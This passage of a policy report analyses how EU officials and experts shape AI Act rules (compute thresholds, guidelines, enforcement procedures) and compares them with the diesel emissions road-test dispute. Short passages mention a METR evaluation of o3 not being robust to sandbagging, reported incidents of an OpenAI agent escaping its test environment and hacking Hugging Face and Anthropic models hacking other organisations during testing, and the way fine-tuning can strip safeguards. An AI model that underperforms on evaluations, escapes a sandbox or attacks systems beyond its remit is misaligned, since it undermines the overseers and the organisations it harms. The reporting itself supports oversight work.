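Politicians have little direct control over the code. Parliament and the Council did not vote on it and cannot veto it, though they could change Article 55 itself. The AI Office can encourage a revision, and in March 2025 the chairs recommended one every two years, with a faster procedure for emergencies. But signatories would have to sign any update, as the chairs noted, so a company that disliked a stricter version could refuse.

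Commission officials can influence what the code requires without reopening the text or asking the signatories to sign again. The signatories agreed to interpret the safety chapter in line with any AI Office guidance on the AI Act, so the Office can change how they should read a word such as "appropriate" by issuing new guidance.

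## Commission guidelines and procedural rules for AI models

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out who has to follow Chapter V. Commission officials wrote the guidelines, which were published on 18 July 2025, eight days after the code of practice. The duties they interpret began to apply two weeks later.

### When a model counts as general-purpose

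The AI Act defines a general-purpose model by its ability to perform a wide range of tasks, which a developer cannot measure directly, so Commission officials used training compute as a substitute. Under the "indicative criterion", a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that Commission experts analysed eight reference models, and that this threshold is roughly the compute needed to train a one-billion-parameter model on a large data set.

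The rule of thumb for training compute (6 × parameters × tokens) gives a similar result. A model with one billion parameters reaches 10^23 after about 17 trillion tokens, and one with eight billion after about 2 trillion. The 10^23 threshold is a hundredth of the 10^25 at which the Act presumes high-impact capabilities, so it covers many models that are far from the frontier. A model with one billion parameters and 5 trillion training tokens, at 3 × 10^22, would normally not be covered.

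According to PYMNTS, a model that only transcribes speech also does not count as general-purpose, even if its developer used as much compute as others spend on a general-purpose model. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* explains that developers are exempt from some of the duties if they release a model under a free and open-source licence, make no money from it and publish its parameters and architecture, unless the model poses systemic risk.

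Because the threshold is indicative, a company whose model exceeds it can still argue that the model is too narrow to count as general-purpose, and the Commission can argue that a model below it is general enough. The Commission has not always presented the threshold as indicative. In August 2025 it announced that general-purpose models "are defined as" those trained with more than 10^23 operations and able to generate language, according to a copy of the text in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*.

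Outsiders saw a draft in April 2025, when the Commission opened a consultation. In *EU Commission* (2025), the law firm Orrick compared that draft with the final guidelines and found that the Commission had changed its position on several points. It expects further changes as the technology develops.

### When a modified model has a new provider

Many companies take an existing model and train it further on their own data. Under the guidelines, such a company becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. If all of these companies became providers, thousands of them would have to write technical documentation and a copyright policy for models they had only adjusted. Technology's Legal Edge, a law firm's blog, explains that the Commission will judge case by case whether a change is significant, but will generally presume it is if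 the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

If a model's original training needed 6 × 10^25 operations, the one-third threshold is 2 × 10^25. A company that uses 3 × 10^25 operations for further training crosses it, while one that uses 1 × 10^25 does not. To reach the threshold, a company would have to train the entire model on about a third as much text as the original developer used.

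Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less compute than the threshold. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on another billion tokens takes about 4 × 10^20 operations. If the original training took 6.3 × 10^24, the threshold is 2.1 × 10^24, about 5,000 times the compute used for fine-tuning. The presumption therefore excludes nearly every business that adapts a model for its own use.

That is sensible for paperwork but less so for safety, because a small amount of training can remove a model's safeguards. The officials left room to deal with this, since a modification below a third can still be "significant". But a company far below that threshold will probably assume it has no duties as a provider, and the AI Office would have to find the company before acting.

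### The draft guidelines on high-risk systems

A second set of guidelines concerns AI systems rather than models. On 19 May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*. Their three parts cover general principles, AI in regulated products and the listed sensitive uses.

Providers most need help with the listed uses, because the Act exempts a system that performs only a "narrow procedural task". For example, recruitment software that copies degrees and job dates from applicants' CVs into a table is probably exempt, but software that scores the applicants is high-risk.

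Now suppose the developer adds a button that hides applicants with less than five years' experience. The software still only reads dates and does arithmetic. But filtering job applications is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and an authority might regard the feature as profiling, which rules out the exemption. The developer has to decide before launch whether the exemption applies, and therefore whether the product is subject to Articles 9 to 15. Officials can move a whole category of software into or out of the high-risk class by including an example like this in guidelines.

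### How the Commission can investigate a model provider

The AI Act allows the Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, demand access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but leaves the procedure to implementing acts. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Enforcement of AI models’ rules in preparation by EU Commission*, reported that national officials were due to discuss the rules on 15 December. The Commission published a draft on 12 March 2026, took comments until 9 April and adopted the final version on 20 July, with a favourable opinion from the committee of member-state officials.

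The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) entered into force on 10 August, eight days after the power to fine. A case that ends in a fine would normally go through these steps:

1. The AI Office asks the provider for documents. It can do this without opening formal proceedings.
2. If it wants to test the model, the Commission adopts a decision specifying what access the provider must give, how and by when. Independent experts can carry out the tests.
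3. The Commission opens proceedings and sends the provider its preliminary findings.
4. The provider can ask to see the Commission's file. It has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages.
5. The Commission imposes a fine or closes the case.

The page limit still allows a provider to submit 235,000 characters, at up to 4,700 a page, and annexes of evidence do not count towards it. The Commission has five years from the end of an infringement to impose a fine. Each step in its investigation restarts the five-year period, up to a maximum of ten years plus any time the case spends in court.

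For access to a model, the Act mentions only application programming interfaces (the connections through which other software uses a model) and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The officials specified that the second phrase can include the model's weights (its trained parameters), the computers that host it, the ability to inspect and modify its state while it runs, and every level of access the provider's own employees have.

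That matters for safety testing. In April 2026 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from AI, supported the list. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) cited a test of OpenAI's o3 by the evaluation group METR, which had warned that its set-up was "not robust to sandbagging" (deliberate underperformance by the model). Uuk argued that nobody could have detected sandbagging in that test without access to the model's internal reasoning.

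Technology companies thought the list went much too far. Their trade association, CCIA Europe (2026), called the reference to employees' access a "dangerous precedent" and wanted interfaces to be the preferred method. The Commission kept the list but required access to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation".

### What changed between the draft and the final act

PPC Land (2026) quoted the March draft at length, so its wording can be set beside the final text:

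| | March 2026 draft | July 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum time to answer preliminary findings | 14 days | 21 days |
| Logs of the Commission's access to the model | Provider may have to "disable and remove" logging | Provider may have to disable logging |
| Experts' conflicts of interest | Commission considers contracts in the previous 12 months | Commission considers at least 12 months, and experts must declare their interests |
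| Provider's doubts about an expert | No formal way to object | Provider can submit reasoned observations, and the Commission can dismiss the expert |
| Reopening a closed case | "At any time" | No mention of "at any time", but still no closed list of reasons |

CCIA Europe had asked for four weeks to reply, and up to two months in complex cases. The Commission settled on 21 days, halfway between its own 14 and the association's 28. The association also wanted a way to challenge experts. The one it got is weak, because a provider's objection can lead to dismissal only if it "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the Act's criteria. The clause also refers to the wrong paragraph of its own article, which suggests that somebody inserted the right to object late and did not renumber the rest.

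FLI got the declarations of interest and a rule on dismissing experts, but not public summaries of evaluation results or a formal way for researchers and civil society to submit evidence. Without those summaries, a member of the European Parliament checking whether the AI Office tests models properly would have to rely on what the Commission chose to disclose.

The two organisations took opposite positions on logging. Uuk argued that a provider able to watch the tests could adapt the model's behaviour to them. CCIA Europe replied that logs are a basic security measure, and that Article 55 itself requires providers to protect their models. The Commission kept the power to restrict logging, but, as in the draft, it can use that power only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require.

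The most important dispute concerned interim measures. The Commission can order a provider to keep a model off the market before opening proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and a first look at the evidence points to an infringement. CCIA Europe objected that the AI Act gives this power only for AI systems, and that an implementing act cannot add to the law it implements. FLI wanted the power extended to the period after proceedings open. The Commission kept the clause and did not extend it.

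The industry's legal argument is a serious one. The Act lets the Commission restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but the two provisions that the Commission cites as its basis for the implementing act cover arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may end in fines. An emergency ban does not clearly fall under either. If the Commission imposed one, the provider could ask the EU courts to annul the decision on that ground. Parliament could have objected that the draft exceeded the Commission's powers, but it could not have blocked the draft.

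Officials wrote a rule that could stop the sale of a model across the EU, and they put it in a text whose stated purpose is procedure. Anyone could read the draft for four weeks, and a trade association and a campaign group both found the clause and argued over it.

### The draft on proceedings over AI systems

The Commission needs separate procedures for AI systems because the 2026 amendment put the AI Office in charge of most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. The new Articles 75c and 75d require an implementing act on how the Commission will enforce the rules for these systems. A draft was open for comment in November 2026.

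The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings*, dated 19 November, broadly supports the draft's limitation periods and its safeguards on access to the file. The institute asks for equal treatment of the parties on time limits and stronger protection for third parties who give the Commission information.

The request for protection follows from Uuk's argument in April that a company which builds products on somebody else's model takes a risk if it complains, because the provider can raise prices or cut off the company's access. FLI wanted the Commission to treat a complainant's identity as confidential by default. The July act protects "business secrets or other confidential information" but has no rule on keeping a complainant's identity confidential.

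The AI Office has promised to keep confidential what it receives through its complaint and whistleblower tools, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). But under the July act, a provider's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the whole unredacted file once the preliminary findings are out. They must not pass on what they read, and the Commission can withhold a document in exceptional cases. Even with these protections, a small company that depends on the provider may be reluctant to complain.

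### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's AI enforcement powers took effect on 2 August. An OpenAI agent had just broken out of its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, as The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reported. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing, according to Fortune (2026).

Few people were available to respond. The Next Web put the safety unit, which is responsible for the most advanced models, at 36 staff. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, replied to a member of Parliament that the unit had more than 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds, out of more than 140 in the whole AI Office (Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit together employed 71 people,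 and the Commission expected about 40 more posts during 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

The Office prefers to talk to providers informally, which suits its small staff. Before August this was all it could do, and it has said that such "technical compliance dialogues" remain its "first tool of choice". The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* says that the Office reserves its formal powers for cases in which talking is not enough.

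It reached that point with some companies within weeks. Virkkunen confirmed to Euractiv on 26 August that the Commission had sent its first formal requests for information. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes two groups of recipients:

- **Some developers of the most advanced models** had to explain how they stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model. The Commission also asked what access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety advice from outside the company and how they monitor a model after release.
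- **More than 30 companies** had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. They had either not published the required summary of their training data or not answered informal questions.

Virkkunen named no companies and said that some providers had not received a request because the Commission was already in close contact with them. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacking incidents.

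Euronews also reported doubts about whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing. The doubt is understandable because EU product law normally applies when a company puts a product on the market. The July 2025 guidelines have a section on a model's lifecycle, so the Office already has its published interpretation to start from. If the Office relies on that interpretation, officials will in effect have decided when a developer's safety duties begin, unless a court disagrees.

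*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) noted that by early October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace of enforcement and the resources behind it. Requests for information are the mildest of the Commission's formal powers.

### How much non-binding guidelines matter

The Commission's guidelines do not bind courts, so they can be seen as only an official opinion. A judge could decide that a model trained with 5 × 10^23 operations is not general-purpose, despite the Commission's compute threshold.

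The law firm Freshfields told its clients in *EU AI Act unpacked #27* that the Commission would base its enforcement on the guidelines. The AI Office's first requests for information partly support this. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office expects providers to have checked whether their models meet the criteria for general-purpose AI and systemic risk, prepared their documentation, and either signed the code of practice or complied in another way. Mätzler's account is informed by the firm's work representing model providers, but the firm also sells compliance services.

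Most disputes will never reach a judge. A company that disagrees with the 10^23 FLOP threshold first has to argue in private with the officials who set it. It can go to court only after the Commission has adopted a decision against it, and by then it has spent months or years under investigation, so for most companies it is cheaper to accept the threshold.

But companies do not follow every text that the Commission publishes. In the summer of 2025 it issued a template for the summary of training data that the Act requires. A year later, dozens of firms had still not convinced the Commission that they were meeting their copyright and training-data duties. Many had ignored the template while nobody could fine them, and had published only a sketchy summary or none at all. How much the guidelines influence companies will depend on whether the AI Office has enough staff to follow up its letters.

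## Diesel emission limits and the committee that relaxed them

The AI Act sets few numbers, so it is usually hard to prove that a technical text has weakened it. By contrast, Parliament and the Council set a numerical limit on car exhaust in 2007. They limited new diesel cars to 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre under a standard called Euro 6, which applied to new models from September 2014. The previous standard, Euro 5, had allowed 180. In October 2015 a committee of national officials approved a road test that a car could pass at 168 milligrams, or 2.1 times the limit. For new models, the figure would fall to 120 milligrams in January 2020, still 1.5 times the limit.

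Diesel exhaust is a major source of nitrogen oxides in European cities, and these gases contribute to asthma and lung cancer. A motion summarised in the European Parliament's *Emissions from light passenger and commercial vehicles (Euro 6)* cited an estimate of 75,000 premature deaths in Europe from one of them, nitrogen dioxide.

### Why the road test needed a tolerance

Carmakers need official approval to sell a new model, and in 2015 authorities checked exhaust emissions only in a laboratory. That September, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software that recognised the laboratory test and switched off the emission controls on the road. Later tests found that almost all recent diesel cars significantly exceeded the emission limit, according to *Opinion of Advocate General Bobek delivered on 10 June 2021* (Bobek, 2021), which was written to advise the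 Court of Justice. The European Commission (2015) put the average excess at 400%, which would mean about 400 milligrams per kilometre for a car with a limit of 80.

The Commission had been working on a road test since January 2011. A driver takes the car through towns, on country roads and on motorways for 90 to 120 minutes while a portable instrument measures the exhaust. The car passes if the reading stays below this value:

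highest permitted reading = conformity factor × legal limit

A factor of 1 would apply the legal limit exactly. The Commission later gave the General Court of the European Union two reasons for a higher one:

- **Instrument error (0.5).** The portable instrument combines three measurements, each of them uncertain, and its settings can drift during the drive.
- **Differences between trips (0.6).** The same car might give different results on a summer afternoon in Estonia and an early winter morning in Luxembourg. The Commission expected this uncertainty to shrink as carmakers designed new models for the road test.

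Adding both to 1 gives the temporary factor of 2.1, and adding only the instrument error gives the final factor of 1.5.

Some tolerance was reasonable, because an authority that ignored measurement error would sometimes reject a car that met the limit. But the size of the error was uncertain. In court, the Commission defended a margin of 0.5 for the instrument, although it had proposed 0.2 in October 2015.

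### How the committee reached 2.1

The Technical Committee – Motor Vehicles, in which national officials vote on Commission drafts, met on 28 October 2015. The European Commission's *Final minutes of the 51st meeting of the Technical Committee* (2015) list what each government's representative asked for. The Commission proposed a factor of 1.6 from September 2017, falling to 1.2 after two years. Twelve member states wanted a higher first factor, and eight of them asked for 2.5 or more. Denmark and the Netherlands wanted stricter rules than the Commission did.

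The carmakers' trade association, ACEA, had sent the committee its views beforehand. Its paper is in the same restricted file as the European Commission's note to the committee, *RDE 2nd regulatory package* (2015). ACEA asked for a first factor slightly above the 2.5 that parts suppliers had suggested, and for about 1.8 later. It argued that a factor of 1.6 would exclude some 80% of current diesel models from the market, and pointed out that carmakers would have to finish designing cars for September 2017 by the second half of 2016.

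The table converts some of these positions into milligrams per kilometre:

| Position | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 1.4 (112 mg) | 1.18 (94 mg) |
| Commission | 1.6 (128 mg) | 1.2 (96 mg) |
| United Kingdom | 2.2 (176 mg) | No figure |
| Spain | 2.3 (184 mg) | 1.6 (128 mg) |
| Sweden | 2.5 (200 mg) | 1.2 (96 mg) |
| Romania | 2.8 (224 mg) | 1.8 (144 mg) |
| Carmakers | Above 2.5 (200 mg) | About 1.8 (144 mg) |
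| **Committee's decision** | **2.1 (168 mg)** | **1.5 (120 mg)** |

The chairman first suggested a factor of 2.1 followed by 1.5, but most of the officials found this too strict. The Commission then offered 2.1, followed by a factor of 1.0 with a "measurement tolerance" of 0.5, and the committee accepted. A car could still pass the second step at 1.5 times the limit, the same as under the chairman's suggestion. But the officials did get a later start for the second step than the Commission had proposed, and a clause keeping carmakers' emission control strategies confidential, which Italy and ACEA had both requested. The Commission promised to review the tolerance every year.

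The minutes record no new measurements that would explain why the instrument's margin rose from 0.2 to 0.5 during the meeting. The resulting factor of 1.5 is halfway between the Commission's 1.2 and the 1.8 or so that carmakers wanted, which suggests bargaining. The higher margin may still have been more accurate, since a later Commission draft put it at 0.43 after more experience with the instruments.

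For the first step, the Commission's scientists had used a model to identify a range of 1.6 to 2.2. The Commission proposed the bottom of that range, and the committee chose a figure near the top. The modelling could support either figure, so the choice depended on how to weigh cleaner air against the cost to carmakers.

Tatì (2020), in *Cities' Legal Actions in the EU*, concluded that the committee procedure had failed to prevent regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it. Carmakers clearly had influence, but the officials also spoke for their governments. The Dutch representative referred to a mandate, and Luxembourg's described the "political will" at home, so ministers could have known what their officials were asking for. The chairman warned that without a positive vote the proposal would go to the Council, where ministers would have to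 take responsibility for the figure.

The committee met behind closed doors, and six delegations complained that they had had too little time to study the changes. The Commission announced both factors the same day. Agence Europe's *Member states water down vehicle emission measures* (2015) reported the next day that the experts had weakened the proposal. Outsiders needed no technical training to compare 168 with 80, but they could not see which governments had asked for what until the minutes came out.

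### Parliament's attempt to veto the factors

The committee worked under the "regulatory procedure with scrutiny", an older form of control over the Commission. After the committee approved a draft, Parliament or the Council could veto it but not amend it. A veto by Parliament needed a majority of all its members, or 376 votes, according to a news report archived by News Sniffer.

In December 2015, Parliament's environment committee voted 40 to 9 for a veto, with 13 abstentions. It argued that the factors amounted to a "de facto blanket derogation" from the legal limit. It wanted the Commission to present a new draft by April 2016, with a factor that reflected only measurement error.

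On 3 February 2016, 317 members voted for the veto and 323 against, with 61 abstentions. Only six votes separated the two sides, but the motion was 59 short of the 376 needed for a veto.

By then the Commission had promised a review clause and proposed a wider reform of car approval. Wired-Gov's *Parliament decides not to veto car emissions test update* (2016) quotes the environment committee's chair, Giovanni La Via, as saying that these commitments followed "intense negotiations". La Via also welcomed the certainty for industry and the prospect of reducing emissions that were then 400 to 500% above the limit. Members could not strike out the factors and keep the rest of the draft. A veto would have left the road test without binding limits until the Commission and national officials agreed on new ones, so a member who disliked the 2.1 factor could reasonably vote to let the draft pass.

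### What the Commission may not change

Paris, Brussels and Madrid asked the EU courts to annul the factors, arguing that the Commission had changed a limit that only Parliament and the Council could change. Legislators can empower the Commission to amend or supplement only the "non-essential" elements of a law. The essential elements are the political choices that legislators must make themselves.

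The General Court ruled for the cities in December 2018. It had several reasons for treating the 80-milligram limit as essential:

- Parliament and the Council had written the limit into the law themselves.
- The law's other provisions existed to make carmakers respect this and similar limits.
- The law allowed the Commission to revise the limits for particulates, the solid particles in exhaust, but gave it no such power over nitrogen oxides.

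The Commission agreed that it could not change the limit but argued that it had not done so, because the 80-milligram limit still applied in the laboratory and the factors only corrected for uncertainty on the road. The judges replied that the law required cars to respect the limit in normal use, so a factor that multiplied the limit changed it in practice.

The court distinguished this from correcting the measurement, which it considered acceptable if the margin of error was small enough. With a margin of 0.5, the authority could learn very little from a reading of 120 milligrams. The instrument could be off by 40 in either direction, so a car that passed with that reading might be emitting anywhere from 80 milligrams, which met the limit, to 160, twice what the law allowed.

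The judges were more sceptical about the extra 0.6 for differences between trips. They thought the Commission should deal with these by making the test route representative or by running more tests. The Commission had already written about 120 pages of rules on how to conduct the test, including limits on speed and altitude. According to *The General Court upholds the actions brought by the cities of Paris* (General Court of the European Union, 2018), the court annulled only the factors and left the rest of the road test in place. It also kept the factors in force for up to 12 months after any unsuccessful appeal, to give the institutions time to change the law.

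### What politicians did with the decision

Germany, Hungary and the Commission appealed. Meanwhile the Commission proposed a law to set the factors directly, which put the decision before Parliament and the Council. In December 2019 the member states' ambassadors agreed to write a factor of 1.43, or about 114 milligrams, into the 2007 regulation. Agence Europe's *Dieselgate, Member States want to maintain control of conformity factor* reports that they also wanted later decisions on the factor to remain political, although several delegations were unhappy about this.

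In February 2020 Parliament's transport committee backed 2.1 for the first step and 1.43 for the second by 38 votes to 7, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament Committee on Transport in favour of maintaining vehicle emission conformity*. Neither vote completed the law, but both show that many politicians were willing to approve openly almost the same figures the officials had chosen in 2015. The officials' committee had, in the General Court's view, relaxed a limit without the authority to do so, but it had not defied a political majority that wanted strict enforcement.

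The appeal then depended on whether the cities could sue. A city can challenge an EU regulation of this kind only if the regulation directly affects its legal position. The General Court had found that it did, because EU law stopped cities from banning cars that had passed the road test. Bobek rejected that reasoning but still considered the cities directly affected, because if new cars polluted more than the law allowed, cities would have to restrict traffic more severely to meet EU air quality rules. On the main question, he agreed that the Commission had exceeded its powers. He reasoned that cars should be compared with the limit carmakers should have respected all along, even if they might be cleaner than before the scandal.

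The Court of Justice did not follow this advice on the cities' right to sue. *The Court of Justice sets aside the judgment of the General Court* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2022) explains that the rule the General Court had relied on concerned the sale of new cars, not their later use. Cities remained free to restrict polluting cars on their own streets, so the factors did not directly affect their legal position. The Court of Justice set aside the 2018 judgment and dismissed the cities' case as inadmissible.

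The Court therefore never decided whether the Commission had changed an essential element. Its judgment removed both the annulment and the deadline for replacing the factors. A government or Parliament could have brought the same case without proving that the regulation directly affected it, but national officials had approved the factors and Parliament had declined to veto them. Bobek had warned of a "constitutionally unhealthy situation" if only the regulated industry could challenge such rules, because the Commission could then avoid litigation by agreeing rules the industry liked.

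### How far the comparison with AI goes

The cities could base their case on a numerical emission limit. But Article 15 of the AI Act requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy, so nobody can calculate how far a lenient standard departs from it, and a court would struggle to identify the limit that the standard had changed.

The AI Act sets a compute threshold of 10^25 operations for general-purpose models, but it expressly allows the Commission to amend that threshold, much as the 2007 regulation allowed it to revise the particulate limits. Anyone who challenged the delegated acts that may limit AI Act duties for regulated products would face the same difficulty, since Parliament and the Council authorised those limits in advance. A challenger could still argue that the Commission had exceeded the conditions they set.

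The procedure also differed from the AI Act's. In 2015 national officials had to approve the draft, and Parliament could then veto it. Under the AI Act, national officials vote only on implementing acts and Parliament can veto only delegated acts, so no Commission act is subject to both checks. Vetoing a delegated act still requires an absolute majority of Parliament's members, so a vote like the one in February 2016 would again let the act pass.

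## What the cases share and how much control politicians keep

The claim that the technical level settles the rules out of political view means that staff write the text, that they make the substantive choice, and that nobody outside sees it. Each of these can happen without the others. The officials who relaxed the diesel limit, for example, met in private, but the Commission announced their decision the same day. The eight cases show different combinations of the three.

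| Case | Who wrote the text | A substantive choice | Who could see it at the time | Who could reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act compute threshold, 2023 | Staff of the three institutions | 10^25 operations instead of 10^26 | Negotiators, then the press on 7 December | Politicians in the trilogue; later the Commission |
| AI Act amendment, 2026 | Staff, with politicians deciding five topics | A narrower duty on model developers to help their customers | Governments, Parliament's negotiators and readers of a leak | Ambassadors or Parliament, before the deal |
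| AI risk management standard | Experts on JTC 21 | Providers set their own criteria for acceptable risk | The committee and the Commission; the public from May 2026 | National standards bodies; the Commission can refuse to cite it |
| AI code of practice | Nine independent experts | Discrimination left off the list of compulsory risks | Anyone, until the last draft in March 2025 | The experts; now only a revision that companies agree to sign |
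| AI guidelines and procedural rules | Commission officials | Emergency sales bans on models | Anyone, during the consultation | The Commission, national officials or the courts |
| Digital identity law | Staff of the three institutions | No extra security requirements for certain certificates | Negotiators and outsiders with unofficial copies | Politicians, before the deal |
| Radio equipment standard | Experts on JTC 13 | Users can go without a password | The committee, its assessors and national standards bodies | The Commission, which did so |
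| Diesel road test | Commission and national officials | 168 milligrams allowed instead of 80 | Officials, then the public on the same day | Parliament or the Council, by veto |

### Who wrote, who chose and who could see

Staff or appointed experts wrote the disputed words in all eight cases. This alone is weak evidence that they held power, because a secretary who types up a minister's decision also writes the words.

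Technical-level drafters made the substantive choice in most of the cases. The clearest examples are the two standards, the code of practice and the Commission's procedural rules, because no minister or member of Parliament voted on their wording. The diesel case is less clear, since some of the national officials were following instructions from their governments. In the 2026 amendment, politicians decided to move machinery out of the AI Act's direct requirements, while staff narrowed the duty on model developers. Nobody outside the talks knows who chose 10^25 floating-point operations as the AI Act's threshold for training compute.

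Secrecy is the weakest part of the claim, because anyone could comment on drafts of the code, the guidelines and the procedural rules. The password note comes closest to meeting all three conditions, because experts wrote it in a closed committee and may have added it after the public enquiry. The clause on browser certificates also met them for a while, but campaigners had seen drafts within two months.

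Politicians often have more power over texts that are drafted less openly. Parliament and the Council must approve every word of a law, though their negotiators agree the final wording in private. The public could read three drafts of the code of practice, but Parliament and the Council had no vote on it. Outsiders see little of how standards are drafted, and politicians cannot change the result either.

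Most of these eight cases came to light because a document leaked, somebody complained or an institution explained itself. Choices nobody noticed are missing, so the cases probably understate how much stays hidden. They also concern unusually important texts, so they may overstate how often drafting changes the substance of a rule.

### How negotiators divide the work

*Inside the black box of trilogues* (Brandsma, Greenwood and colleagues, 2021), an introduction to a collection of research articles, reports 1,185 political trilogues on 346 laws between 2014 and 2019, or about 3.4 per law. The average for the next five years was about 3.3, excluding laws that needed no trilogue.

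Technical meetings are much harder to count because there is no public record of them. The AI Act had five political trilogues in all, but there were nine technical meetings in the four weeks before the last trilogue.

The most detailed account of what happens in trilogues is a doctoral thesis, *The Corridors of Power in Brussels* (Egendal 2025), which is based on 62 interviews with participants and observation of three trilogues. The interviewees included 24 Parliament staff but only four elected members, and no commissioner agreed to take part. The thesis therefore mostly describes the process as staff see it.

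According to Egendal, staff usually discuss every point first, even those politicians have reserved for themselves. They send a point up to politicians if the institutions' positions differ substantially and the matter is important enough. Staff often judge whether both conditions are met. A parliamentary assistant said, for example, that whether a deadline should be three or four days was "not something I would ask politicians to sit and decide". An adviser estimated that staff reach agreement on about 90% of points, although the remaining 10% may well include most of what matters.

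Numbers and deadlines normally go to politicians, partly because negotiators can trade them in small steps. Definitions are harder to classify because they look technical but can determine whom a law covers. The compute threshold is a number, but it also in effect defines which models belong in the systemic-risk class. Egendal's rule of thumb suggests that politicians would have wanted to see it, which makes it slightly more likely that at least one of them saw it.

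### The case that politicians stay in charge

Delegation can itself be a political decision. In *Explaining the reliance on technical meetings in trilogue negotiations*, Laloux and Hoppe use interviews and documents to study how politicians (the "principals") delegate work to staff (the "agents") and check it. They note that the use of technical meetings varies between laws, depending on what politicians decide in political meetings.

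Politicians also have ways to check on their staff. In the Commission, departments report to the commissioner's private office and meet it regularly to get instructions. An ambassador who leads the Council's side has a coordination team. In Parliament, advisers from rival political groups watch each other, and any of them can ask to refer a point to the politicians, although one adviser told Egendal that the other groups could sometimes ignore a small one. The thesis found no major conflict between what staff and their politicians wanted.

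Governments can still refuse a finished deal. In February 2024, ambassadors failed to approve the trilogue agreement on a law for people who work through apps such as delivery platforms. The law passed after further work. Such refusals are rare, but negotiators know they are possible and have a reason to avoid them.

Politicians may also want a vague text. Negotiators use the term "constructive ambiguity" for wording loose enough for each side to read its own position into it. An official in the Council's secretariat told Egendal that lawyers sometimes had to leave poor drafting alone because the compromise was fragile. In 2022, ministers in the Council similarly left the details of the rules on general-purpose AI to a later Commission act. If politicians leave a term open on purpose, the experts who later define it are doing a job that politicians gave them, which is a better defence of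 the technical level than the argument that its work is merely technical.

Laloux's (2024) statistical study, *The effect of trilogues on the European Commission's success in legislative negotiations*, found that informal talks did not change the Commission's proposals more than the formal procedure did. The study treated laws on which Parliament and the Council already agreed separately, since these could otherwise distort the comparison. The result also makes it less likely that negotiators in closed talks can rewrite laws as they like. But it concerns how much a text changes, not who decides on the changes, and replacing 10^26 with 10^25 is a very small edit even though it makes the figure ten times smaller.

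### Why politicians rarely reverse a text

Politicians can reverse a choice made at technical level only if they notice it. One ambassador told Egendal that during the country's Council presidency there was time to read a briefing only in the car or in the hour before the trilogue. A parliamentary assistant said that nobody takes minutes at technical meetings, although some members have their own staff take notes. In the Commission, a member of a commissioner's private office described a "power struggle" with departments that sometimes preferred to report orally.

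One parliamentary adviser said that sometimes nobody checks the list of points that count as technical. If somebody later asks why a point is on the list, they are told that everyone agreed to it. Staff are also under pressure to send up as few points as possible.

That pressure may have grown. Another adviser recalled that in 2009 almost everything started at the political level, and staff received only uncontroversial points or the exact wording of a compromise. By 2020, the adviser said, staff dealt with everything first and passed what they could not solve to the politicians. This is one person's memory, but it fits the AI Act negotiations of 2023 and 2026, when politicians at the first trilogue told staff to work on the entire proposal.

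Politicians can lose track of a text even after they have agreed to it. An assistant described a trilogue at which the presidency declared a deal before Parliament's team had seen the wording. When the text arrived a week later, it contained the opposite of what Parliament thought it had agreed. Nobody wanted another trilogue, so staff had to renegotiate the point without their politicians. This account makes Svenja Hahn's complaint about the AI Act's biometric rules more plausible but does not confirm it.

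Parliament as a whole seldom overrules its negotiators. Del Monte reports that members challenged 20 of the 187 negotiating mandates that committees adopted between 2019 and 2024, and lost every time. The other members may still have some control without voting a mandate down, because a committee that expects a challenge can write a mandate that most of them will accept.

Vetoes of Commission acts depend even more on somebody noticing in time. No act in the eight cases was vetoed, and Parliament had no veto over most of the disputed texts. Because a veto needs a majority of all members, an abstention has the same effect as a vote for the Commission. If the 61 members who abstained in the diesel vote had supported the veto, it would have passed with two votes to spare.

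### Whether closed meetings keep politics out

Some researchers expected closed talks to turn political disputes into technical ones. Two studies from 2019 suggest that this is too simple.

*Preparatory Bodies as Mediators of Political Conflict in Trilogues* (Ripoll Servent and Panning, 2019) examines the private meetings where Parliament's rapporteur and shadow rapporteurs work out a common position. It draws on interviews with participants and seven months of observing the Commission and Parliament. It compares a law on funding European political parties, which attracted little outside attention, with a package of asylum laws that bitterly divided Parliament.

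The two largest groups mostly settled the party funding law between themselves and held few of these meetings. The asylum laws needed far more, and one participant counted 21 or 22 rounds on the most disputed one, compared with the usual four or five. Public controversy had pushed the decisions into private meetings, where members could compromise without an audience. The public committee then voted on what they had agreed.

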